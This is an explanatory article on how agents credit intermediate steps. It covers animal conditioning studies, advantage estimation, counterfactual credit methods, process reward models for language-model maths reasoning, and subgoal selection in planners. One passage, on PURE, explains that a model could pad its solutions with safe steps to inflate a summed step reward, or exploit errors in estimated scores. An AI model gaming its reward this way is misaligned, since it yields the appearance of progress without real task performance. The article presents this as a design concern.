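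Mice in the 600-second group began licking in anticipation after an average of 8.8 trials. The 60-second group took 94 trials, not counting two mice that never showed signs of learning. Total training time was about the same in both groups. In the smaller number of mice whose dopamine the researchers measured, dopamine responses to the tone appeared after 3.6 trials in the 600-second group and 36 in the 60-second group. The researchers found the same kind of scaling when the tone came before a shock.

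In the chain example, the learning rate was 0.5 however long the agent waited between episodes. Burke and colleagues argue against theories of this kind, which treat each pairing of cue and reward as a separate lesson of fixed size. In their alternative, a reward prompts the animal to look back and learn which cues came before it. A temporal-difference model could match the data if its learning rate grew with the time between rewards, but the theory doesn't explain why it would. Both groups of mice ended up licking about equally often on average. The results therefore raise doubts about how a cue acquires its value, but not about whether that value comes from the reward.

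### Devaluing the outcome

In a 1981 experiment, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson tested more directly whether an action still depends on its outcome. They taught rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets, then took the lever away and gave the rats free pellets, followed by injections of lithium chloride, which made one group feel sick. By the third of these sessions, none of the rats in this group would eat the pellets.

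The next day, the lever was back but no longer produced anything. The rats that had learned to avoid the pellets pressed less than the others from the start of the test. They had never felt sick after pressing the lever, and without pellets during the test, they couldn't learn that pressing now led to something unpleasant. The usual explanation is that they combined two separate lessons, that the lever produced pellets and that pellets were now unpleasant. On this explanation, which not every psychologist accepts, the value of pressing still depended on the value of the pellets.

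Adams found a limit to this flexibility in 1982. He let some rats make 100 rewarded presses and others 500, and then made both groups averse to the pellets. The rats with less training pressed much less in the test, whereas those with more training pressed about as much as before. Extensive practice seems to have turned pressing from a means to an end into a habit.

A habit like this may not be a new terminal goal. An agent with a stored value for pressing would stop after enough unrewarded presses, while an agent that enjoyed pressing for its own sake could continue indefinitely. Adams's test shows only that the rats' behaviour did not immediately adjust to the pellets' new value.

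An agent using the successor representation would also pass the 1981 test. The rats had to adjust to a change in the outcome's value, but the lever had led to the same outcome throughout training. An experimenter has to change where a step leads to tell this kind of agent from a planner.

### Tests with people

Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced a task in 2011 in which a person makes two choices on each trial. The person first picks one of two pictures, A or B. Picture A leads to situation X 70% of the time and to situation Y otherwise, while picture B has the opposite odds. In X or Y, the person makes a second choice that may win money, and the chances of winning change slowly over the session.

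Trials with an unusual transition best distinguish the two kinds of learner. Suppose someone picks A, lands in Y and wins. A learner that credits its first choice with the win will be more likely to pick A again. A planner will be more likely to pick B, since Y now looks better and B leads there more often. Daw and colleagues found signs of both patterns in people's choices, and brain signals in the striatum reflected both kinds of value.

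People in this task treated X and Y partly as means that they could reach by a better route. But they learned how good X and Y were by making choices there, so the task gives more evidence about the link between an action and a subgoal than about the link between a subgoal and its outcome. A mixed pattern also doesn't prove that two learning systems are at work, because someone who planned every choice but misunderstood the odds could produce a similar pattern.

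Another task changes the outcome and the route separately. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a version in which participants learn two sequences of three images, with a different reward at the end of each sequence. They then see each sequence only from the second image onward. In one condition, the rewards have switched places. In the other, the third images have switched places, but each still leads to its original reward. Both changes reverse which starting image leads to the better reward, and participants must choose between the starting images without seeing the full sequences again.

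An agent with only stored values would fail in both conditions, and a planner would succeed in both. The successor representation handles the switch in rewards but has trouble with the switch in images. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* reports that Momennejad and colleagues found the same difficulty with changed routes in people. Their participants also had trouble when a change in rewards required different choices along the way. A successor representation has this weakness too, because its expected visits are accurate only if the agent keeps behaving as before. People therefore seem to update the value of an early step more easily when the outcome changes than when the path to it changes.

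One explanation for these mixed results is that the brain relies on whichever kind of value seems more reliable. Daw, Yael Niv and Dayan proposed in 2005 that planning is more reliable early on, when an animal has little experience, and that stored values become comparably reliable with practice. This would explain the behavior of Adams's overtrained rats. In *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026) built a simulated navigation agent that similarly blends stored and planned values according to how reliable each appears. It learned faster and navigated more safely than standard methods, though other components that steered it away from danger may account for some of the improvement.

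### Value without a comparison

An agent can also recompute the difference a step is expected to make, instead of the value of a state. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) proposes that people value a means by this expected difference. In his example, Miriam wants a flu vaccination because she expects to be better off with it than without it. If she were already immune to flu, the vaccination would have almost no value for her. His formula adds up such differences, as Vroom's can, and then adds any value the step has in itself.

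Temporal-difference learning makes no such comparison. With enough experience, a robot learns the workshop's true value. A planner with a perfect model would calculate the same value, but neither can tell from that number alone whether visiting the workshop helps.

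## When a step's contribution is negative

Whether a visit to the workshop helps depends on what the robot would do otherwise. A step's contribution is how much it raises or lowers the expected outcome compared with a stated baseline. If the baseline is driving straight to the address, a visit's contribution to delivery before noon is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, the same number as its instrumentality in Vroom's theory.

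In the invented examples below, a step's contribution is its reward plus the value afterwards, minus the value of the alternative. The contribution is negative when the step is worse than the alternative. A negative reward for the step isn't enough to show this, and neither is a low value afterwards, which means that the agent's prospects after the step are poor.

| Step | Reward for the step | Value afterwards | Value of the alternative | Contribution |
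|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying a workshop fee to protect the parcel | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| Taking a side road when already very late | 0 | 0.15 | 0.05 | +0.1 |
| Leaving a clear main road when ahead of schedule | 0 | 0.9 | 0.97 | −0.07 |

The fee is worth paying. Taking the side road improves the robot's chances of arriving on time, although they remain poor. Leaving the main road reduces its chances, although it will still probably arrive on time.

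A step can bring an immediate gain and still have a negative contribution. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, tested learning programs on a chain of steps with a reward of 1 at the end. At every step, the agent could instead take a shortcut that ended the task at once and gave slightly less than half that reward. If the shortcut gives 0.5, its contribution is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 for an agent that would otherwise have reached the end.

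### Choosing a baseline

The robot currently visits the workshop on 40% of its trips and drives straight to the address on the rest, so its overall chance of delivering before noon is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.44. Compared with the robot's current behaviour, a visit contributes 0.2 − 0.44 = −0.24.

Reinforcement learning researchers call this second comparison the advantage of an action. It is the value of taking the action minus the average value of what the policy would do in the same state:

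A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. V(s) is the total reward it can expect from s before it has chosen an action. The advantage of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s), so driving straight to the address has an advantage of 0.6 − 0.44 = +0.16. Many learning methods improve a policy by making actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

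The advantage of a visit depends on how often the robot already visits the workshop. If it did so on 95% of its trips, its average chance of delivering before noon would be 0.22, and the advantage of a visit would be only −0.02. Each visit would still do as much harm compared with driving straight to the destination, but the average would come almost entirely from trips that also included a visit.

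With more than two options, changing the baseline can also reverse the sign of a step's contribution. Suppose the robot could instead stop at a depot across town, which would leave it only a 0.1 chance of delivering before noon.

| Baseline | Chance of delivery before noon | Contribution of a workshop visit |
|---|---|---|
| Certain failure | 0 | +0.2 |
| Stopping at the depot | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| Current behaviour, with 40% visits and no depot | 0.44 | −0.24 |
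| Driving straight to the address | 0.6 | −0.4 |

When success brings a reward of 1 and failure brings 0, a state's value is its contribution compared with certain failure (top row), so it can't be negative. This is why the workshop's value is positive even for an outcome it makes less likely.

A bad policy can also give a harmful step a positive advantage. If the robot went to the depot on half its trips, to the workshop on 40% and straight to the address on 10%, its average chance of success would be 0.19. Visiting the depot would then have an advantage of +0.01, and training would at first make depot visits slightly more common. Once the robot had learned to go straight to the address more often, the average would rise above 0.2 and the advantage would turn negative.

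A shortcut with a negative contribution can look almost harmless to an agent that hasn't learned the rest of the task. If the chain with shortcuts has ten steps and each shortcut is worth exactly 0.5, an agent that chooses at random will almost certainly take a shortcut eventually, so the value of continuing from the first step is only about 0.501. For this agent, the advantage of taking the first shortcut is about −0.0005, compared with a contribution of −0.5 for an agent that would complete the chain.

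Li and her co-authors started every program with a recording of one successful run. Even so, all the standard methods they tested failed on chains of 15 steps or more. Their own method worked on longer chains, though less reliably as length increased. It needed fewer attempts than the others but no less simulation overall, because it simulated 16 alternative runs for each real one.

### Working backwards from the outcome

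A learner without a table of probabilities has to estimate contributions from experience. It could try each action many times and compare the results, but this is slow if it rarely takes one of them. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) proposed working backwards from what happened. The agent learns how likely it is to have taken an action, given the state it later reached, and divides this by how often it takes the action in general. A ratio above 1 means the action made the later state more likely, and a ratio below 1 means it made that state less likely.

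In 100 typical trips, the robot visits the workshop 40 times and delivers before noon on 8 of those trips. It drives straight to the address 60 times and delivers before noon on 36 of them. So only 8 of the 44 early deliveries, about 18%, followed a visit. Dividing 0.18 by 0.4 gives a ratio of about 0.45, and subtracting 1 gives −0.55. If the robot counts −0.55 for each of the 44 early deliveries and 0 for every other trip, the average over all 100 trips is about −0.24, which is the advantage again.

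The method lets the robot learn about visits from trips on which it drove straight to the address. It also drops rewards that an action didn't affect, because their ratio is 1 and the subtraction leaves them with zero weight. In one test, Harutyunyan and her co-authors gave the agent a long path to a goal and a shortcut that was worth taking. Their method estimated the shortcut's advantage well even when the agent seldom took it.

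The two versions tested failed in different conditions. The version that works backwards from later states failed when the agent couldn't tell two important states apart. The version that works backwards from the total reward did no better than a standard method when random noise made the totals hard to interpret. Both versions also have to learn the backward probabilities, and *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) still described learning them efficiently from limited data as an open question.

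Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023), in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, found another problem with working backwards from states. Suppose the robot's final state includes whether the parcel has workshop straps. Every early delivery with straps must have followed a visit, so the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 and the visit gets a credit of +1.5. Every early delivery without straps gives the visit a credit of −1. The average over 100 trips is still correct, at (8 × 1.5 − 36 × 1) ÷ 100 = −0.24. But a single trip can make a harmful step look very helpful, so the robot needs many trips to find the right answer.

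Meulemans and his co-authors call these misleading credits "spurious contributions". In the extreme case, where every sequence of actions leads to a different state, the method becomes equivalent to REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that credits each action with all the reward that follows it.

Their alternative, counterfactual contribution analysis, works backwards from the reward or the object that provides it. The agent compares the probability of getting that reward after an action with the probability of getting it under its usual policy. For the robot, every early delivery now gives a visit a credit of −0.55, with or without straps.

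One test of the method used a corridor where an agent had to pick up a key, then collect apples for small rewards, and finally open a door to a treasure. With 100 steps between the key and the door, and with exact contributions supplied, the new method solved the task almost immediately. REINFORCE did only slightly worse than hindsight credit assignment, which treated picking up the key as relevant to every apple because the states recorded whether the agent had the key.

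The new method has a weakness when different objects give equal rewards. When an apple was worth as much as the treasure, a version that identified outcomes only by the size of the reward did noticeably worse, but one that learned to recognise the objects still did well. Spurious contributions could also return if every state had its own unique reward. Errors in the learned probabilities can also bias the estimates.

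### Contribution on a single run

Advantage measures what an action does on average. One day, the robot might visit the workshop and then meet a closed bridge that would have made it late even without the visit. The visit contributed nothing to that delay, although visits usually make lateness more likely. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the reasoning needed here as working out what would have happened under a different action "with everything else remaining the same".

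Li and colleagues simulate a run again, replacing some of its actions with a baseline policy's choices. Where the new run matches the original, they reuse the same chance events so that luck affects both runs equally. They then divide the credit among the actions using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each action's effect across every combination of the other actions. This averaging matters when steps depend on each other. Picking up a key, for example, is useful only if the agent goes on to open the door.

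One test separated skill from luck. The agent's first choice led either to a branch where its last action determined the reward or to one where chance did. When the rewards were noisy, the new method learned to choose the skill branch more reliably than all the others. Without noise, several older methods did as well or better.

They also calculated credits for a 13-step run in which an agent picked up a key, unlocked a door and walked to a goal. When the baseline was an agent that acts at random, nearly every step received similar credit, because one mistake could spoil the whole run. When the baseline was an agent that takes the shortest path to the goal and ignores walls, the steps after the door received almost no credit, because the baseline agent would have taken them too. The credit went to picking up the key, unlocking the door and the moves in the first room that the baseline agent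 would have got wrong.

### Scoring the steps of a written solution

A language model that solves a maths problem in writing also passes through intermediate states. Each state is the problem plus everything the model has written so far, and each new step is an action. If a correct final answer has a reward of 1, the value of a state is the chance that the model will go on to answer correctly. If a step lowers the value from 0.6 to 0.3, its contribution is −0.3. This is also the step's advantage, because the earlier value of 0.6 is an average over everything the model might have written next.

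An outcome reward model scores only a finished solution, while a process reward model scores each step. Researchers at first trained process reward models on people's ratings of individual steps, which are expensive to collect. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) introduced a way to label steps automatically. As *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) describes it, researchers have a model complete a partial solution many times and record how often these completions, called rollouts, reach the right answer. If 3 out of 10 rollouts succeed, the latest step scores 0.3.

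Training with such scores raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small language model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. On the harder MATH problems, its accuracy rose from 28.6% to 33.0%.

However, a rollout score measures the value of a partial solution, not the contribution of its latest step. Setlur and his co-authors show how this can mislead a program that explores several partial solutions and keeps only the most promising. In their example, one step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 and another raises it by 0.20. If the first step takes a solution from 0.60 to 0.55 and the second takes another from 0.20 to 0.40, a program that ranks by value will favor the first step, because it credits that step with the progress made before it.

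"Rewarding Progress: Scaling Automated Process Verifiers for LLM Reasoning" scores each step by its progress, meaning the change in the chance of success from before the step to after it. It adds this score to the usual reward for a correct answer. Progress is measured by having a separate "prover" policy complete the partial solutions in place of the model being trained. Using the trained model's own progress would add nothing, because standard training already takes that model's advantages into account.

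The prover must be neither too weak nor too strong. A very weak prover fails after almost any step, and a very strong one succeeds after almost any step, even one that only restates the question, so in both cases the chance of success hardly changes from one step to the next. One way to make a suitable prover is to let the original model try K times and keep a correct answer if it finds one. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K.

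Suppose a step raises p from 0.1 to 0.2. For a prover with four attempts, the chance of success rises from 0.34 to 0.59, so the step counts as progress of 0.25. A prover with 100 attempts was already almost certain to succeed, so the same step counts as almost no progress.

Setlur and his co-authors tested the approach on Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Searching with progress scores was more than 8% more accurate than using an outcome reward model to choose among finished solutions. In reinforcement learning, the scores improved accuracy by more than 6%, and the models needed only about a sixth to a fifth as much data. Automated process reward models had previously improved on outcome reward models by only 1% to 2%. Some provers helped even though they were weaker than the model being trained, because they succeeded after good steps and failed after bad ones.

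Measuring progress also limits what a model can gain by padding its solution. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes the argument behind PURE, a 2025 method. If a solution's total is the sum of its step scores, a model can learn to add safe steps that raise the total without helping to solve the problem. This doesn't work when each score is the exact change in the chance of success, because the scores then add up to the final chance minus the starting chance, whatever the steps in between. For example, if the chance goes from 0.6 to 0.3, then 0.9, then 1, the step scores are −0.3, +0.6 and +0.1, which add up to 0.4. If the scores are estimates, a model may still be able to exploit errors in them.

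### Which sentences change the answer

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) also used rollouts to find out which parts of a solution matter. They studied a 14-billion-parameter version of the DeepSeek R1 reasoning model, using one correct and one incorrect solution to each of ten difficult maths problems. For each sentence, they compared the final answers from 100 rollouts that kept the sentence with those from 100 rollouts that started just before it.

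The analysis counted only replacement sentences that differed in meaning from the original. Otherwise, if a model nearly always writes the same thing at some point, the replacement would be much like the original, and the original would seem unimportant. The robot's advantage shrank for the same reason when it visited the workshop on 95% of its trips.

Sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or went back over earlier work had more effect on the answer than sentences that carried out calculations. A calculation may be necessary, but an earlier decision often makes it nearly inevitable. The study measures a sentence's importance by how far it shifts the distribution of final answers, regardless of whether the shift is for better or worse, so a sentence that ruins a solution can score as highly as one that rescues it. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to check whether the share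 of correct answers rises or falls.

Rollouts take a lot of computation, so some newer methods use signals that require less. *Step Potential Advantage Estimation* (2026) estimates progress from a model's confidence and correctness partway through a solution, and uses that estimate to discourage needless checking after the model has solved the problem. In *InT* (2026), the model compares its own attempt with a solution written by a person, finds the step where it went wrong and proposes a replacement. This relies on the fact that comparing a step with a correct solution is easier than solving the problem from scratch.

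*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) instead changes some of the model's parameters and measures the effect on its confidence in the answer. This test can show that a step influences the answer, but influence alone doesn't show that the step helped, because a step may make the model more confident in a wrong answer.

### Credit in agents that use tools

Similar methods apply to language-model agents, which use tools to work through long tasks. *TRACER* (2026) deals with how much of each tool's output an agent should keep in its context, the text it can still refer to. A single reward for a whole session doesn't show which tool's output the agent should have kept, so the method gives each tool its own score. The score is the amount of text saved by shortening the tool's output, minus the predicted later loss compared with keeping the output in full. Shortening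 an output always saves space immediately, but its contribution is negative if the later loss is greater than the saving.

*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) reviews methods that remove or replace one event in a run and rerun everything after it. An event's contribution is the result of the original run minus the result of the altered one. Whether the event is removed or replaced can change the sign of its contribution. If an agent makes a poor web search that still turns up something useful, removing the search makes the result worse, so its contribution is positive. Replacing it with a better search improves the result, so in that comparison its contribution is negative.

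CausalFlow replaces a step in a failed run and checks whether the run then succeeds. C3 keeps the conversation before a decision fixed and tries different messages from one agent. CAR uses Shapley values to handle redundant events, such as an agent finding the same fact in two documents. Removing either document alone doesn't change the outcome, so both seem to contribute nothing, even though the agent needed at least one of them.

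The comparison can also apply to a whole agent. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), a "Thinker" helps a second agent, the solver, solve problems. The Thinker's contribution is the pair's reward minus what the solver earns alone. If the solver would have succeeded alone but fails after reading the Thinker's ideas, that contribution is 0 − 1 = −1. With a shared reward, both agents would have received 0.

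### Noisy estimates and later recovery

A step's contribution is the difference between two estimates, so it is affected by the errors in both. Suppose a step lowers the true chance of a correct answer from 0.6 to 0.3. With 8 rollouts before the step and 8 after it, the estimated change has a typical error of about 0.24, so the harmful step could look harmless. With 100 rollouts at each point, the error falls to about 0.07, which is small enough to detect a drop of 0.3 but not one of 0.05. Reducing the error to half the size of that smaller drop would take around 800 rollouts at each point. The solutions that Bogdan and colleagues studied had 144 sentences on average, so even 100 rollouts per sentence requires more than 14,000 for one solution.

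A model can reach the correct answer even if some of its earlier steps made that less likely. In one example, the model has to find how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. It first assumes that each of the five digits needs four binary digits, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the first of those 20 digits is an unnecessary zero. The share of rollouts that end correctly falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rises sharply at sentence 13, where the model sets out to convert the number to decimal first. It later finds that its two answers disagree, checks its work and explains the mistake.

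The sentences that pursued the wrong answer had a negative contribution overall, even though this solution eventually reached the right one. Their value already included the chance that the model would recover. Stopping the model at sentence 13 and demanding an answer would have missed the recovery, because the model still answered incorrectly at that point. Bogdan and his co-authors did not formally study error correction, so one example can't show how often such recoveries happen.

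A mistaken step can have a positive contribution if the agent reliably learns something from it. Setlur and colleagues argue against scoring steps only by whether they are mathematically correct, partly because a model may need to write trivial or even incorrect steps to reach an answer. Suppose a model has a 0.5 chance of success, which falls to 0.3 when it tries an approach that doesn't work. Sometimes it then sees why the approach failed, and its chance rises to 0.7. The attempt contributes −0.2 because the model doesn't see the reason often enough. If it always did, its chance after the attempt would already be 0.7, and the attempt would contribute close to +0.2. But a model that learns to avoid the attempt while its contribution is negative may never get enough practice to make it worthwhile.

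## How planners choose subgoals and when subgoals do harm

A planner has to choose its own subgoals, often from a huge number of possible intermediate states. Its choices affect both the quality of its plan and how much computation it needs to find one.

### Splitting a long search into short ones

Suppose a planner can choose among four actions at each step and the shortest plan has eight steps. Trying every eight-action sequence means checking 4⁸ = 65,536 sequences. If the planner already knows a state halfway along a good plan, it can search for a four-step route to that state and another from there to the goal. Each search covers 4⁴ = 256 sequences, for a total of 512.

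The saving disappears if the halfway state isn't on a good route, or if the first half of the plan interferes with the second. Most real planners also avoid rechecking states, so subgoals save them less. But the number of sequences grows so fast with length that planners for complicated settings nearly always use subgoals.

*Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for a simulated household. Planning over every basic action would be intractable, so a language model proposes subgoals, such as a cup filled with liquid, and a conventional planner searches for actions that achieve each one. If the planner finds that no plan exists, the language model has to propose a different subgoal. The language model may only propose lasting changes to the house, so standing next to the sink doesn't count as a subgoal.

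### Landmarks, bottlenecks and options

Some subgoals are landmarks, which are facts that must be true at some point in every successful plan. If a parcel is locked in a depot, for example, an open depot door is a landmark for delivering it. In 2001, Julie Porteous, Laura Sebastia and Jörg Hoffmann published a method for finding landmarks automatically. To test a fact, the planner removes every action that could make it true and checks whether the goal can still be reached. This check can be as hard as the original problem, so the planner uses a simplified version of the problem in which actions never undo anything. If the goal can't be reached in that version, the fact must be a landmark, but the simplified check misses some landmarks.

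Reaching a landmark can't lower the chance of success compared with never reaching it, but reaching it too early can still do harm.

The landmark test requires a description of what every action does. A learner without one can look for bottlenecks in its own experience. In 2001, Amy McGovern and Andrew Barto proposed doing this by looking for states that appeared consistently in successful runs but not in unsuccessful ones. In a grid of two rooms joined by a doorway, their program identified the doorway, and the agent then learned a separate policy for reaching it.

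A bottleneck doesn't have to be on every route. For example, a building's front door can be a bottleneck even if there is also a back door. Betweenness centrality is one measure of how close a state comes to being a bottleneck. It is the share of shortest routes that pass through the state, averaged over all possible starting points and goals.

In 1999, Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh proposed the option as a general form for policies that reach subgoals. An option consists of the states in which an agent may start it, a policy to follow while it runs, and a rule for when it stops. The agent can choose an option the same way it chooses a basic action. In one of their examples, a grid of four rooms, each option took the agent from anywhere in a room to one of the room's doorways. With these options, a planner could spread value outwards from the goal a room at a time, rather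 than one square at a time as it did with only basic actions.

If an option starts in state s, takes k steps and ends in state s′, the agent's new estimate of the value of s is

R₁ + γR₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹Rₖ + γᵏV(s′)

This is the temporal-difference learning target extended to k steps. Once the agent knows the value of the state where a ten-step option ends, it can pass that value back to the state where the option began in a single update, instead of moving it back one step per episode.

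### Choosing subgoals by progress

Landmarks and bottlenecks depend on the layout of a task. An agent can also judge a possible subgoal by how much closer reaching it would bring the agent to its current goal. This requires a goal-conditioned value function V(s, g), which estimates the value of state s when the goal is g. If the agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches the goal, with no discounting, V(s, g) is minus the number of steps left. A good subgoal is then a state that is easy to reach and leaves far fewer steps to the goal. Some programs train one policy to pick such states and another to reach them.

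An agent most needs subgoals when the goal is far away, which is also when its value estimates are least reliable for distinguishing good states from bad ones. Zhang (2026), in *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation*, explains this with two policies that collect the same rewards until the final step, where one reaches the goal and the other fails. Their values n steps earlier differ by only γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, the difference is 0.37 at 100 steps from the end and about 0.007 at 500 steps, so even a small estimation error can hide it.

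Zhang's method, RSIQL, learns from a fixed set of recorded runs and uses intermediate states only during training. For each state in a recording, it looks at the state 25 steps later and checks whether

V(later state, g) − V(current state, g) > 0.6 × C

C adjusts for discounting and would be 25 without it. The run must then have come more than 15 steps closer to the goal in 25 steps. If it has, RSIQL raises the reward for the current step from −1 to 0. If the run wandered and ended up only 5 steps closer, the reward stays at −1. The threshold thus compares the run's progress with what a direct route would have achieved in the same time. Zhang trains the value function for this check beforehand and keeps it separate, because otherwise the altered rewards would influence which steps RSIQL rewards.

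Zhang compared RSIQL with versions that cancelled the penalty on different steps. The scores below come from two mazes that a simulated four-legged robot has to cross and from a simulated kitchen task.

| Steps with no penalty | Large maze | Ultra maze | Kitchen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2 | 31.5 | 31.7 | 38.8 |
| Random steps, as many as RSIQL selects | 49.3 | 31.5 | 35.7 | 38.8 |
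| Every step with a state 25 steps later | 46.2 | 38.3 | 41.2 | 41.9 |
| Steps that pass the progress check | 79.8 | 68.8 | 69.3 | 72.6 |

Extra rewards helped little unless they marked real progress. In the large maze, rewarding steps without the check gave lower scores than adding no rewards, though results varied so much between training runs that this drop may be due to chance. Zhang warns that rewarding ineffective intermediate states can bias an agent towards detours. RSIQL also has the weakness it was designed to reduce, because it relies on estimated values to recognise progress. It did less well on some long navigation tasks where the agent had only images. HIQL, a rival method that picks subgoals while acting, beat it on the medium and large mazes but not on the largest ones.

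A subgoal may also be worth reaching because of what the agent would learn there. In *Language and Experience*, Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) built a program that plays unfamiliar video games while working out their rules. It keeps 20 candidate versions of the rules. It scores each possible subgoal, such as touching a certain object, by combining how much the subgoal is expected to contribute to winning with how much the 20 versions disagree about what would happen. The program is more likely to choose subgoals with high scores, so it may touch an object that probably won't help it win if doing so would settle an important question about the rules.

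### How people trade plan quality against effort

Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, argue that people choose subgoals that make planning easier without making their plans much worse. In their model, the value of heading for a subgoal z from state s is

R(s, z) = −(expected steps in the plan + expected time spent searching for it)

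The planner picks the sequence of subgoals with the highest total. The model then scores a set of subgoals by its average performance over all the trips a person might need to make, because people reuse the same subgoals for many tasks.

One of their examples is a person who wants to walk from work to the post office and has rarely made the trip. Suppose, with invented figures, that the direct route is 10 steps long and takes 40 units of search to find, for a total of −50. Going by way of a familiar café takes 12 steps but only 15 units of search, for a total of −27, so the person should go by the café. Once the person knows the direct route by heart, it needs no search and becomes the better choice.

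To test the model, Correa and colleagues asked people to find their way around small networks of eight connected places. Earlier studies had mostly used networks with an obvious bottleneck, where nearly every theory predicts the same subgoal. The researchers instead drew 30 networks at random from a much larger set and analysed the answers of 806 people, each of whom learned one network. Participants made 60 trips, during which they could see only the connections from their current place. Half of the trips were short ones that the researchers added so that people wouldn't just name the places they had visited most. Afterwards, participants named places they would pass through or use as subgoals on ten trips.

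Among the theories that derive subgoals from a purpose, the best predictor of people's answers was the search-cost model with a search method that tries short plans first and then gradually longer ones. But betweenness centrality predicted the answers even better. Correa and colleagues suggest that people use something like it as a shortcut for estimating search costs. This can't be the whole explanation, because calculating betweenness requires finding the shortest routes between all pairs of places, which participants were unlikely to be doing.

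There is less evidence that people's stated subgoals guided their movements. When a trip had several equally short routes, people's routes passed through the subgoal they later named 75.3% of the time, compared with 70.5% for routes chosen at random from the same set. People who more often said they would use no subgoal tended to take longer routes. This fits the idea that subgoals help, but putting less effort into the task might explain both tendencies.

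### When reaching a subgoal obstructs the rest of the plan

A subgoal can be part of the final goal and still be the wrong thing to do first. The standard example is the Sussman anomaly, which Gerald Sussman wrote about in the 1970s. Blocks A and B are on a table, and block C is on top of A. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. The planner can move only one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of that block.

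Suppose the planner treats the two parts of the goal as separate subgoals and starts with A on B. It moves C to the table and puts A on B. It then has to put B on C, but it can't move B without taking A off again. If it starts with B on C instead, that takes only one move but leaves A at the bottom of a stack of three. The planner then has to take the whole stack apart to get at A.

The best plan is to move C to the table, put B on C and then put A on B. The next table shows how the first subgoal affects the total number of moves.

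| First subgoal | Moves to reach it | Moves still needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on B | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| B on C, with C still on A | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Nothing on A | 1 | 2 | 3 |

With a reward of −1 for each move, starting with either part of the goal contributes −5 − (−3) = −2 compared with the best plan. A planner that measured progress by counting the finished parts of the goal would miss this. After putting A on B, it would count the task as half done, although it would still be three moves from the end, the same as at the start. After putting B on C, it would be further from the end than when it began.

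Both parts of the goal are landmarks, since every successful plan has to make them true, but reaching either too soon adds two moves. The planner therefore also needs an order for its landmarks, which Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia's work provides. If the planner would have to undo one landmark to reach another, it reaches the other one first. In this case, it clears A, puts B on C, and then puts A on B.

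A planner can always take a stack of blocks apart, but a mistake in Sokoban can be permanent. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto target squares and can't pull them back. Putting a box on a target makes the puzzle unsolvable if the box blocks the only way to another target, even though the move looks like progress.

### When a subgoal costs more search than it saves

Keeping a subgoal in mind also has a cost, even if the planner never goes there. Steven Minton studied this cost in the 1980s with PRODIGY, a planner that learned rules from problems it had solved and used them to guide later searches. Each rule saved work when it applied, but PRODIGY had to spend time checking whether it did. With enough rules, the checking could take longer than the search it was meant to shorten. Minton called this the utility problem, and measured a rule's worth as

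utility = (average saving when the rule applies × how often it applies) − average cost of checking it

PRODIGY estimated these quantities and discarded rules with negative utility. A rule could be correct and still not be worth keeping.

The same problem arises when a planner stores a route to a subgoal as one extra action. In the earlier example, the planner had four actions and needed eight steps, so it had 4⁸ = 65,536 sequences to check. If it adds a stored route that covers four of those steps, the plan has only five steps with five choices at each, or 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences. But on another eight-step task where the route doesn't help, the planner has to check 5⁸ = 390,625 sequences, about six times as many as without the route. The stored route reduces the average amount of search only if it helps on at least 84% of tasks.

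In experiments reported in a 2008 paper, Nicholas Jong, Todd Hester and Peter Stone found that the standard ways of adding options to reinforcement learning agents improved learning only in limited circumstances. They explained this largely by how options change where an agent goes while it explores. For example, an option that runs to a doorway can help an agent leave a room it has already searched, but it keeps taking the agent away from a goal in the middle of the room.

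Whether a subgoal helps also depends on how the planner searches. Correa and colleagues found that a subgoal halfway along a route reduced the work for two systematic search methods but increased it for a random walk, which moves to a random neighbouring state at every step. If three states are all connected to each other, a random walk from one of them takes two steps on average to reach either of the others. Requiring it to visit the third state before the goal doubles the average to four steps. A subgoal adds nothing to the average length of a random walk only if every route to the goal passes through it.

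### Plans inside networks that play Sokoban

In all these examples, a person designed the planner or the rule for choosing subgoals. Researchers have also looked for plans inside neural networks that learned to act by trial and error, without a built-in planner or a model of their environment. Much of this work is on DRC, a network design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. DRC networks play Sokoban well, and solve more puzzles when they have extra time to compute before their first move. This suggests that they plan, but learned rules of thumb might produce similar behaviour.

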